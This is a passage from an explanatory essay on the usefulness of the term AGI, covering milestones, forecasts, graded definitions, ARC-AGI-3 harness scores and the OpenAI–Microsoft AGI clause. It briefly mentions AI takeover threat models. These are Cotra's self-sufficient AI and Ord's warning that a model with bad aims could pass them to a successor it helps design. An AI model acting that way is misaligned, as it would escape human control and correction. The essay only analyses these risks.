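This shows that people need some term for a large future change, but it needn't be AGI. Toner suggests "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", which is longer but harder to misunderstand. A ministry could name an office using that phrase, but it would then have to tell the staff what to prepare for.

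### Milestones with names

In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, Toner offers four milestones for that purpose and describes the change each could bring. The last column of the table adds who would have to prepare.

| Milestone | What it could lead to | Who would have to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | AI that improves itself faster and faster | AI companies and their regulators |
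| AI as adaptable as people | Massive job losses that never reverse | Labour and finance ministries |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI that could dispense with humans | Security agencies and industrial regulators |
| AI with moral status, perhaps because it is conscious | A radical change in how people treat AI | Legislatures and courts |

Cotra has done the most to make the first of these exact. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to a field's output if all the people in it disappeared. Call the share of output lost H, and call the share lost if all the machines disappeared M. She defines three thresholds:

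- adequacy, when H falls below 100 per cent, so that machines alone can produce at least something;
- parity, when M is greater than H, so that losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people;
- supremacy, when H is below zero, so that output would rise without people.

Farming hasn't even reached adequacy. Without farmers the tractors would stand idle, so H is 100 per cent, though M is probably well over 90 per cent. The two can add up to more than 100 because people and machines depend on each other. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner can now only slow the computer down.

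In 2026 Cotra judged that AI research was probably still short of adequacy. She expected progress to stop within weeks if companies replaced all their researchers with AI agents, though she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn otherwise. She guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone close to parity for programming alone. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

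To prepare for automated AI research, a government would have to focus on a few companies. It would want the right to know how much of their research AI is doing, inspectors to check, protection against theft of the models, and legal power to slow the work down. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* takes a first step toward measuring this automation. It lists more than sixty research tasks and rates how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. The government would need all this in place before parity. Ord points out that if five years of progress happened in one year, society might miss the smaller accidents that normally lead to regulation. A model with bad aims might also pass them on to a successor it helped design.

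AI as adaptable as people calls for almost none of these measures, since inspectors at AI companies wouldn't help an unemployed clerk. Governments usually respond to job losses with retraining, which is sensible when machines can do only some jobs. Suppose a course costs $20,000 and raises a worker's pay by $8,000 a year, so that it pays for itself in two and a half years. If AI can learn the new job within a year of the worker's starting it, the course won't pay for itself, and the government would do better to give people an income that doesn't depend on finding work. It would also need new sources of revenue, because it could no longer raise much from taxes on wages. These changes wouldn't stop a model from corrupting its successor.

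Cotra's preferred milestone is self-sufficient AI. She defines it in Planned Obsolescence as a set of AI systems, with the robots, chip factories and power stations they need, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She chose it because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would shut itself down. She thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. People who say that AGI is already here may find this absurd. She sees that as a point in the milestone's favour, because it exposes a disagreement that the word AGI hides.

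Self-sufficiency would come too late to serve as a warning, though. Cotra notes that AI might control the world while still relying on people for physical work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* she expects policymakers to get more use from weaker versions of the question, such as how many people it would take to keep a given number of AIs running and how much those people would need to know.

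The journalist Garrison Lovely proposes replacing AGI with a single concept, the "Obsoleting Machine", which produces labour. In Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, he writes that it could join a team indefinitely, do a job from start to finish and make ordinary employment unnecessary. Lovely compares current models to a consultant you can hire only once, who reads the notes left by earlier consultants, does a limited amount of work and then has to be replaced. He stresses how much the last tenth of a per cent can matter, since self-driving cars and customer service agents still need people to step in.

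The name is better than AGI in one respect, because people can see from it what they stand to lose. But it is as broad as AGI, and people would argue about when employment had become superfluous just as they argue about when AI became general. Lovely also thinks that whether the machine is possible matters far more than whether it is a few years or a few decades away. That may be true for someone deciding whether to worry, but the date matters a great deal to someone deciding how many radiologists to train.

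Named milestones have weaknesses too. Nobody may notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to machines that could barely do it. Cotra calls one of her own cut-offs, an H of 25 per cent for full automation, pretty arbitrary. A milestone that is easy to grade can also mislead, as GDPval did, which is why *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* recommends real tasks with economic consequences. Any list can also leave out the change that comes. A planner who watches only Toner's four milestones could miss a change outside them, so a looser idea like AGI has some value alongside the list.

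### What the forecasts are forecasts of

If AGI is a guide to long-range planning, forecasts of its arrival should help planners. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests that planners need to read such forecasts carefully. The median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

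Machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Lichfield's point that a job is more than a collection of tasks might explain a gap of a few years, but hardly one of 69. More likely, researchers associated "tasks" with tests and "occupations" with jobs such as nursing and plumbing. A pension fund would expect the change during its younger members' careers if it used the first date, but only after their deaths if it used the second.

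The 2026 forecasts disagree nearly as much. The figures in the table come from the list of AGI questions on the prediction site Metaculus in July and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
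| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, does well on language puzzles and school mathematics, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and gets a robot to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
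| Institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

These four estimates are for different events. The second Metaculus question depends partly on robotics, and on someone running the test with the model car. The Institute's question leaves out robots but includes every kind of office work, so one profession that is hard to automate could delay the answer for years. Its dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent. Multiplying that by the 50 per cent chance they gave for 2050 under this assumption yields only about 40 per cent, so without the assumption their median date would be later than 2050.

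Wording can't explain the whole gap between 2028 and 2050, because the questions were also answered by different people. But Cotra says that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. A minister who reads "AGI by 2032" in one briefing and "AGI by 2050" in another may be reading forecasts from experts who hardly disagree.

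Planners learn more when a question is repeated in the same words, because the answers can show a trend even if they are inaccurate. In the next edition of AI Impacts' survey, the first date moved from 2047 to 2042. Ord reports that the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Even sceptics can learn from this that informed people keep being surprised in the same direction.

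Short-term changes in AGI forecasts are harder to use, because a ministry that rewrote its plans after each one would not have time to carry them out. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how forecasts shortened in early 2025 and then lengthened until they were longer than before the excitement began. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he reports that opinion had already begun to move back toward shorter timelines by the time he published. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

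It is also hard to hold anyone to a vague forecast. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, in line with its chief executive's talk of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to write a more precise version of the prediction before anyone could judge whether it had come true, and put the chance that it would at about 6 per cent.

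### Ord's list of mistakes

Ord thinks forecasts of AGI can still help people who read them properly. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he lists fourteen common mistakes, including using the same words to forecast very different things.

People make several mistakes when they judge progress toward AGI. They assume that the current benchmark is the last one, when AI may have one more layer of ability to master, or ten. They extend trends without knowing what level would count as AGI. Even if METR's time horizons keep growing exactly as they have, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AGI. They assume that money and computing power will keep growing at the same rate. They are too impressed by fluent answers. They also treat AI research as only programming, or as a long series of small improvements, when it may need rare new ideas.

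Ord also explains why AI develops some abilities before others, although people expect them to arrive together. AI improved fastest at mathematics and programming because it could attempt a problem, check the answer and try again many thousands of times. Learning to run a café the same way would require it to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first.

A related mistake is to confuse intelligence with capability. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who has more potential than anyone in the building but still starts in an entry-level job. Nobody would make the graduate head of Apple, because that job takes experience of the company, relationships and trust. He guesses that the delay could be anything from six months to 20 years, depending on the job, though many copies of one system could pool what they learn, which might shorten it. Even so, the possibility of a delay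 gives planners a reason to ask what AI will do as well as what it could do, another distinction on Ord's list.

The remaining mistakes concern uncertainty. People dismiss experts who disagree with them, and they remember a single year but forget the range around it. Kokotajlo is well known for expecting powerful AI soon. In early 2026 his most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from about three years to a hundred. Ord thinks "we don't know" is a better summary of such forecasts than any year.

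### Planning without a date

Ord warns ministers against treating "we don't know" as permission to believe whatever suits them. He imagines a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right and earthworks to divert the lava in case the second is. It would be foolish to prepare for only one of these forecasts.

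Wide ranges also affect which projects are worth starting. If a project would become worthless should transformative AI arrive before it is finished, its expected value falls in proportion to the chance of that happening. Ord gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80 per cent of its value. Even if the chance were one in two, the project would need to be only 1.8 times as valuable when finished to match a one-year project with a 10 per cent chance of being overtaken. New research fields, treaties and institutions can be worth far more than 1.8 times as much.

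One commenter on the forum accepted the wide ranges but thought most people should work on the near future. The commenter argued that such work is easier to target, that the world will be less prepared if AI comes early, and that the results will mostly still be useful if it comes late. This disagreement is about the value of the projects, and a better definition of AGI wouldn't resolve it.

The hospital board can use the same reasoning. Its trial of the X-ray reader doesn't help it decide how many training places to fund, because the trial covers one version of one system. But the loose idea that AI may or may not be able to do most of a doctor's work by the late 2030s is enough reason to avoid commitments the board can't reverse. It might fund places a few years at a time and have trainees learn procedures and patient care as well as reading images. To decide when to cut places, the board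 needs a milestone, such as AI that reports on every common type of scan without a radiologist in hospitals where the law allows it. That could happen before anyone agrees that AGI exists, or years after most people do.

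## Whether a precise definition can rescue the concept

A planner can work with a loose idea of AGI, but deciding whether AGI has arrived requires a definition that different judges would apply the same way. Togelius doubted that anyone could write one, because someone would always have to decide which tasks count. Researchers have tried three main approaches. Google DeepMind grades systems on a scale instead of setting a single threshold. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns something new. OpenAI's president gave all three approaches a public test in September 2026, when he suggested that his company had built AGI.

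### Levels instead of a line

Morris and colleagues modelled their "Levels of AGI" on the levels of automation that engineers use for self-driving cars. They rate a system's performance and separately classify it as narrow or general. The table shows where they put some well-known systems from 2023 and earlier.

| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
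| Competent | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| Expert | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| Virtuoso | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Superhuman | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None yet |

A general system gets the highest level that it reaches on most tasks, but Morris and colleagues decline to say what share counts as "most". They suggest that a system earns a level by passing the majority of a suitable benchmark, yet they also expect the required share to be very high. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and a system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on 130 of them. The system is a Competent AGI if a majority is enough, but only an Emerging one if it has to pass 90 per cent.

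They don't supply the benchmark either. They think people from many disciplines and organisations need to choose the tasks, and that testers should keep adding new ones. In the meantime, it is easier to show that a system falls short of a level than to show that it has reached it, because a critic only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, hoped in his newsletter Import AI (2023) that people trying to define AGI in policy could point to these levels. A legislator who did so would still have to choose the tasks and the pass mark, which are the parts people argue about.

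In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a successor that avoids the list of tasks by testing mental faculties. Burnell and colleagues name ten: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI and to a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the percentage of these adults the AI beats on each faculty, without adding the ten results together.

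Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from that result. All their examples are hypothetical, because good tests don't yet exist for many of the ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

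The two Google DeepMind frameworks also compare machines with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues would compare the hospital's X-ray reader with adults who can read X-rays. Burnell and colleagues would compare its perception with that of adults who finished secondary school, hardly any of whom can read X-rays. A system could beat 99 per cent of that second group and still be much worse than a radiologist.

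### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition so far. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals an educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each of them. The paper bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of studies of which mental abilities correlate. The list has ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, and a system is AGI when it scores 100 per cent.

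| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

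Each ability consists of smaller skills with their own points. In reasoning, for example, induction (working out a rule from examples) is worth four points, deduction and understanding what other people think are worth two each, and planning and adapting to feedback are worth one each. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and let graders judge whether an AI can do them, using the best tests available at the time. Because the tests aren't fixed, a company can't easily train a model to pass them. But two graders may reach different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

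Both models scored zero on storing memories, which means neither could retain what it learned from experience. If a radiologist corrects such a system on Monday, it will make the same mistake on Tuesday unless someone gives it the correction again. Developers compensate by letting a model read very long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are.

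Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. An employer who mostly needs office work might give knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics 20 per cent each and split the remaining 40 per cent equally among the other seven. That would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 74 per cent. Another employer, whose new staff have to learn the job, might give 30 per cent to storing memories and split the rest equally, which would make GPT-5's total 44 per cent.

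However, the weights can't change the final verdict, because a system with full marks for all ten abilities scores 100 per cent whatever each is worth. They do matter to people who use the total to judge how far away AGI is. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 would reach 100 per cent about two years after GPT-5's release with the office employer's weights, and nearly six years after it with the other employer's. A line through two points is a poor forecast, but the two estimates would differ by almost four years even if the employers agreed on what the models can do.

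Adding up the marks also hides weak spots. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its worst part, and warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent but no long-term memory would be badly impaired. If the score strictly followed that comparison, it would be the lowest of the ten marks, and GPT-5 would get zero. The researchers recommend publishing all ten marks, but people mostly repeat the total.

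It is also unclear how many people would pass. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which goes beyond having a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

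Another difficulty is that a test that works on people may measure something else in a machine. Aguilera Briones points out that a long record of testing humans shows that graders can apply a test consistently, but not that a machine's score means the same as a person's. For example, retelling a story an hour after hearing it tests a person's memory, but it tests reading in a chatbot that still has access to the full text.

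The scores are also getting old. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 per cent score is for a model from the summer of 2025 and is weak evidence about the best models now.

### Learning new games

Chollet discounts skill that comes from built-in knowledge or long practice, so his ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people find easy without training. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

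ARC-AGI-3, the current version, puts an AI into simple turn-based games without instructions. The AI has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by the people who finished it. An AI scores well if it finishes the levels without using many more actions than that, so random trial and error doesn't help much.

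OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent and its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness. The harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can see of its earlier moves.

| How much reasoning Astra did | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
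| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and shortens the record when it gets too long. Memory made far more difference than extra reasoning, since Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

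That summer, OpenAI had found that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The model therefore kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

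The right score depends on what someone wants to know. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That harness also treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

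The higher score is probably a better guide to what customers get. The adapter gives Astra no information about the games, and the human players could remember their plans from one move to the next. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, although they concede that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when you hand them a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues would more likely see the adapter as another workaround for missing memory. A definition can specify the test and the pass mark exactly and still not settle which score should count.

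Even the lower score, 62.7 per cent, may be better than a typical person's. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent, presumably because the standard for each level comes only from the people who finished it. That estimate may not cover the same games as Astra's score, and OpenAI has an interest in it, but it suggests that Astra's score isn't a failure.

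### Why ARC Prize didn't call it AGI

In a comment for OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

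ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill that a human can learn, so a few dozen actions in a small puzzle world are weak evidence that a system meets it, however well the system chooses them.

The definition also leaves open what "as efficiently" refers to. Astra used fewer actions than people did, but its cheapest run through the games cost about $17,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game, and it estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The action count leaves out everything a model learned before the game began. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have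 to devour the whole internet first. Astra learns faster than most people if only practice at the new game counts. If training counts too, Astra has had vastly more practice than any human player, and its victory is much less impressive by Chollet's own standard.

### Claims of arrival

*“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang also claimed that AGI had arrived, Brockman shared the claim and wrote, according to Business Today, that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

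Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, and called this an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He published his own ten-point definition and said that Astra met one or two of the points.

Business Standard compares Astra with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Astra has moved closer to the autonomy that the charter requires. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it completed 72.6 per cent of tasks at about 40 minutes each, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7 per cent at 75 minutes. But Astra scored only 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and none of these figures shows that it outperforms people at most paid work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that Astra did no better than Sol on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.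 On this evidence, Astra hasn't met the charter's definition.

Live Science also reports that OpenAI changed some of its published figures around the launch. An early draft gave Astra 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and the final page gave 99.9. Two Stanford researchers blamed "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with small changes until the score is as high as possible. This change may have a more innocent explanation, since ARC Prize lists both scores, one for the maximum reasoning setting and one for high. Still, a company that can choose among several settings will tend to report a flattering score, and a precise definition prevents that only if it also fixes the settings.

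Marcus's side has a problem too, because he has endorsed conflicting definitions. In 2022 he proposed five tests of AGI, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. In 2025 he co-authored a definition with Hendrycks that leaves out physical skills. An AI without a robot body could be AGI under the later definition but never under the earlier one. Both definitions are fairly clear, but a company could still pick whichever suited it.

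Others think AGI arrived years before Astra. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the chatbots of the time were already AGI because they could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and do things nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still thinks so. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a machine has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word well. He considers the first large language models general, although they were barely articulate.

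Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial, but they also require good performance, so they put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version of AGI at Emerging, the lowest level for an AI. The levels make it easy to see that the two sides disagree about how good a general system has to be to count as AGI, and hardly at all about what chatbots could do in 2023.

Chen and colleagues made a similar claim in a February 2026 *Nature* comment, which defined general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Whether a system meets that definition depends mostly on what counts as sufficient. Someone who thinks passing exams in fifty subjects is enough will agree that AGI is here, but someone who also expects a machine to remember what happened last week won't.

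### One claim and five kinds of definition

Aguilera Briones designed his framework, which he published in June 2026, for arguments like these. He doesn't propose another definition. He asks how well each existing one would work as a public standard, and marks it low, partial or high on five questions:

- Can competent judges turn it into a test and agree on the result?
- Does it require breadth, over a range that nobody can change after seeing how a system did?
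- Does it state whether a system must set its own goals?
- Does it specify whom or what to compare the system with?
- Does the same rule keep the same meaning over time?

He refuses to add the marks together. He also records who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, who decides that a system has passed, and who may change the rule. A definition can do well on all five questions and still let the company that profits from the verdict decide whether a system has passed.

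The table gives his verdicts on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It also shows what has changed since his evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Family | His verdict | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes, if judges accept the claimant's choice of tasks | Models do better on more tasks |
| Economic value, as in OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers broadly | Employers still prefer people for most jobs |
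| Levels, as in Morris and colleagues | No, only Emerging | Models are stronger, but nobody has fixed the tasks or the pass mark |
| Human ability tests, as in Hendrycks and colleagues | No, mainly because of memory | Their website has added no newer scores |
| Learning efficiency, as in Chollet | No, because the best 2025 competition entry scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 | Astra scores far higher, but ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI |

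The mention of a well-educated adult makes the claim sound stronger than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison, but they require a system to match that adult in all ten abilities. The claim only requires a system to beat the adult at many tasks, which the claimant can choose after seeing what the system is good at. Aguilera Briones gives the performance family his lowest marks for this reason.

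Aguilera Briones wrote the claim, chose the definitions and did the scoring himself. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether other people using his questions would give the same marks. His evidence on learning efficiency was weak even at the time, because ARC Prize runs its competition under strict limits on computing power, so the 24 per cent didn't measure what the biggest models could do.

Astra has now done extremely well on the kind of ARC-AGI test that earlier models failed, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, still says it isn't AGI. This can look like changing the standard after a model has met it, although ARC Prize announced its position in advance. It also plans harder tests on open-ended invention and on AI that improves itself. Aguilera Briones gave definitions based on learning efficiency only a partial mark for stability, because scores on one version of the test can't be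 compared with scores on the next. In practice, ARC-AGI can show that a system isn't AGI but can't show that it is. A sceptic can keep using it to deny that a system is AGI for as long as people find puzzles that are easy for them and hard for machines.

### What grading leaves undecided

Graded definitions address some of the critics' objections. Toner complained that people use "AGI" to mean different things. If they said "Competent AGI" or "above the human median on all ten faculties" instead, they would at least know that they disagreed. Grades also suit systems with uneven abilities, because a profile can show both excellent mathematics and poor memory, while a single verdict would leave one of them out.

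The five levels in Google DeepMind's framework deal less well with the complaint that AGI is too binary. They replace one threshold with several, and a system that moves from the 49th to the 50th percentile crosses one of them even though it has hardly changed. The framework also applies the term "AGI" to every general system from ChatGPT upwards. A company can therefore announce AGI, cite the framework accurately, and rely on readers not to ask which level it means.

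Narayanan and Kapoor raise a harder objection, doubting that any definition would help people decide what to do differently. Morris and colleagues partly agree, since they use a separate scale to describe how much independence people give a system. It runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that acts entirely by itself. They predict which abilities will make each arrangement workable, and expect AI to work as an equal collaborator once it reaches Competent AGI. But they say people needn't grant all the independence a system could handle. A driving instructor, for example, might want a car that can't drive itself, however good self-driving cars become. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) makes the related point that these levels describe people's choices about deployment and don't measure how far a system directs itself.

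The hospital board therefore can't work out from the X-ray reader's level how many reports a radiologist should check. It needs to measure the system's reliability in its own setting. Morris and colleagues warn that a system can perform at one level in tests and a lower one in use. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write the instructions that brought out its best work.

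A profile of general ability can also miss dangers. Morris and colleagues note that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter, for example if it becomes expert in chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can attack power grids or design a pandemic virus. A government that waited for a total of 100 per cent before acting on those could act too late.

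A precise definition is more useful to forecasters, who need a question they can repeat, and to researchers, who can see from a score of zero on memory what to work on next. Aguilera Briones admits that he designed his questions for public verdicts and that people with other purposes would weigh them differently. A definition meant to trigger precautions early should tolerate some false alarms, but one that decides whether a company keeps its rights under a contract shouldn't. Even an exact definition of AGI that everyone agreed on would probably serve one of those purposes badly.

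## What happened when decisions relied on AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which the arrival of AGI would have cancelled rights worth billions of dollars. This contract is the best-documented case of a large decision that depended on the concept of AGI. The companies repeatedly rewrote the terms, then stopped relying on AGI before anyone had to decide whether it existed.

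### A licence that ended at AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to become an ordinary product company. Its solution was to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, as quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. AGI itself would stay outside the deal. According to Heise's *General artificial intelligence*, the clause excluding AGI was meant to prevent Microsoft from misusing it.

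The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that the companies had copied the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter almost word for word. In 2023, VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would apply the definition. Once they decided that OpenAI had reached AGI, the new system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and the other commercial terms.

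It is as if the hospital leased its X-ray reader under a contract that would end when the vendor's board decided the system had become a real doctor. The hospital wouldn't know what the board would count as a real doctor, and the vendor could profit from deciding that the system was one.

Jin (2025), in *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence*, reports that some Microsoft executives immediately considered the clause arbitrary and unenforceable, but that chief executive Satya Nadella accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI. The contract also restricted Microsoft from developing AGI on its own until 2030.

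### A definition worth $100 billion

In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion in total, according to investor documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024.

Heise summarises this definition of AGI as a model that generates at least $100 billion in profit, but the wording Willison quotes refers to the ability to generate it. The difference matters because an accountant can add up what a company has earned but not what its systems could earn. A new model might be able to bring in $100 billion at today's prices, for example. If a competitor then released an equally good model and prices fell by 90 per cent, the first model might no longer count as AGI, even though it could still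 do everything it did before.

The profit test made sense for Microsoft, since the investors could expect their full return before OpenAI cut anyone off. It suited the clause's original purpose much less well. If the aim was to keep very powerful AI out of commercial hands, the danger could come long before the profits. The profits could also come from millions of people paying for a good office assistant, without the AI being dangerous at all. And because OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, a test based on profit made AGI look very distant, however fast its models improved.

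### How the clause became leverage

By 2025 the clause mattered mainly as a bargaining tool. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed approval from Microsoft, its biggest backer, which had by then invested more than $13 billion in it. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, titled after Microsoft's sceptical view of AGI claims, reports that OpenAI was considering an antitrust suit against Microsoft. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology until 2030, and Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, describe a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board as the only risk to that access. Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025), and wanted to remove the clause or keep exclusive access even after AGI.

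In October 2025 they reached a settlement under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The table compares the earlier terms, the October 2025 terms, and the terms that replaced those six months later.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | Since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Nobody has to |
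| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Excludes AGI | Runs through 2032 and includes models after AGI | Runs through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Last until AGI | Last until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Ends at AGI | Ends at verified AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first | No mention in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | AGI falls outside the commercial terms | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
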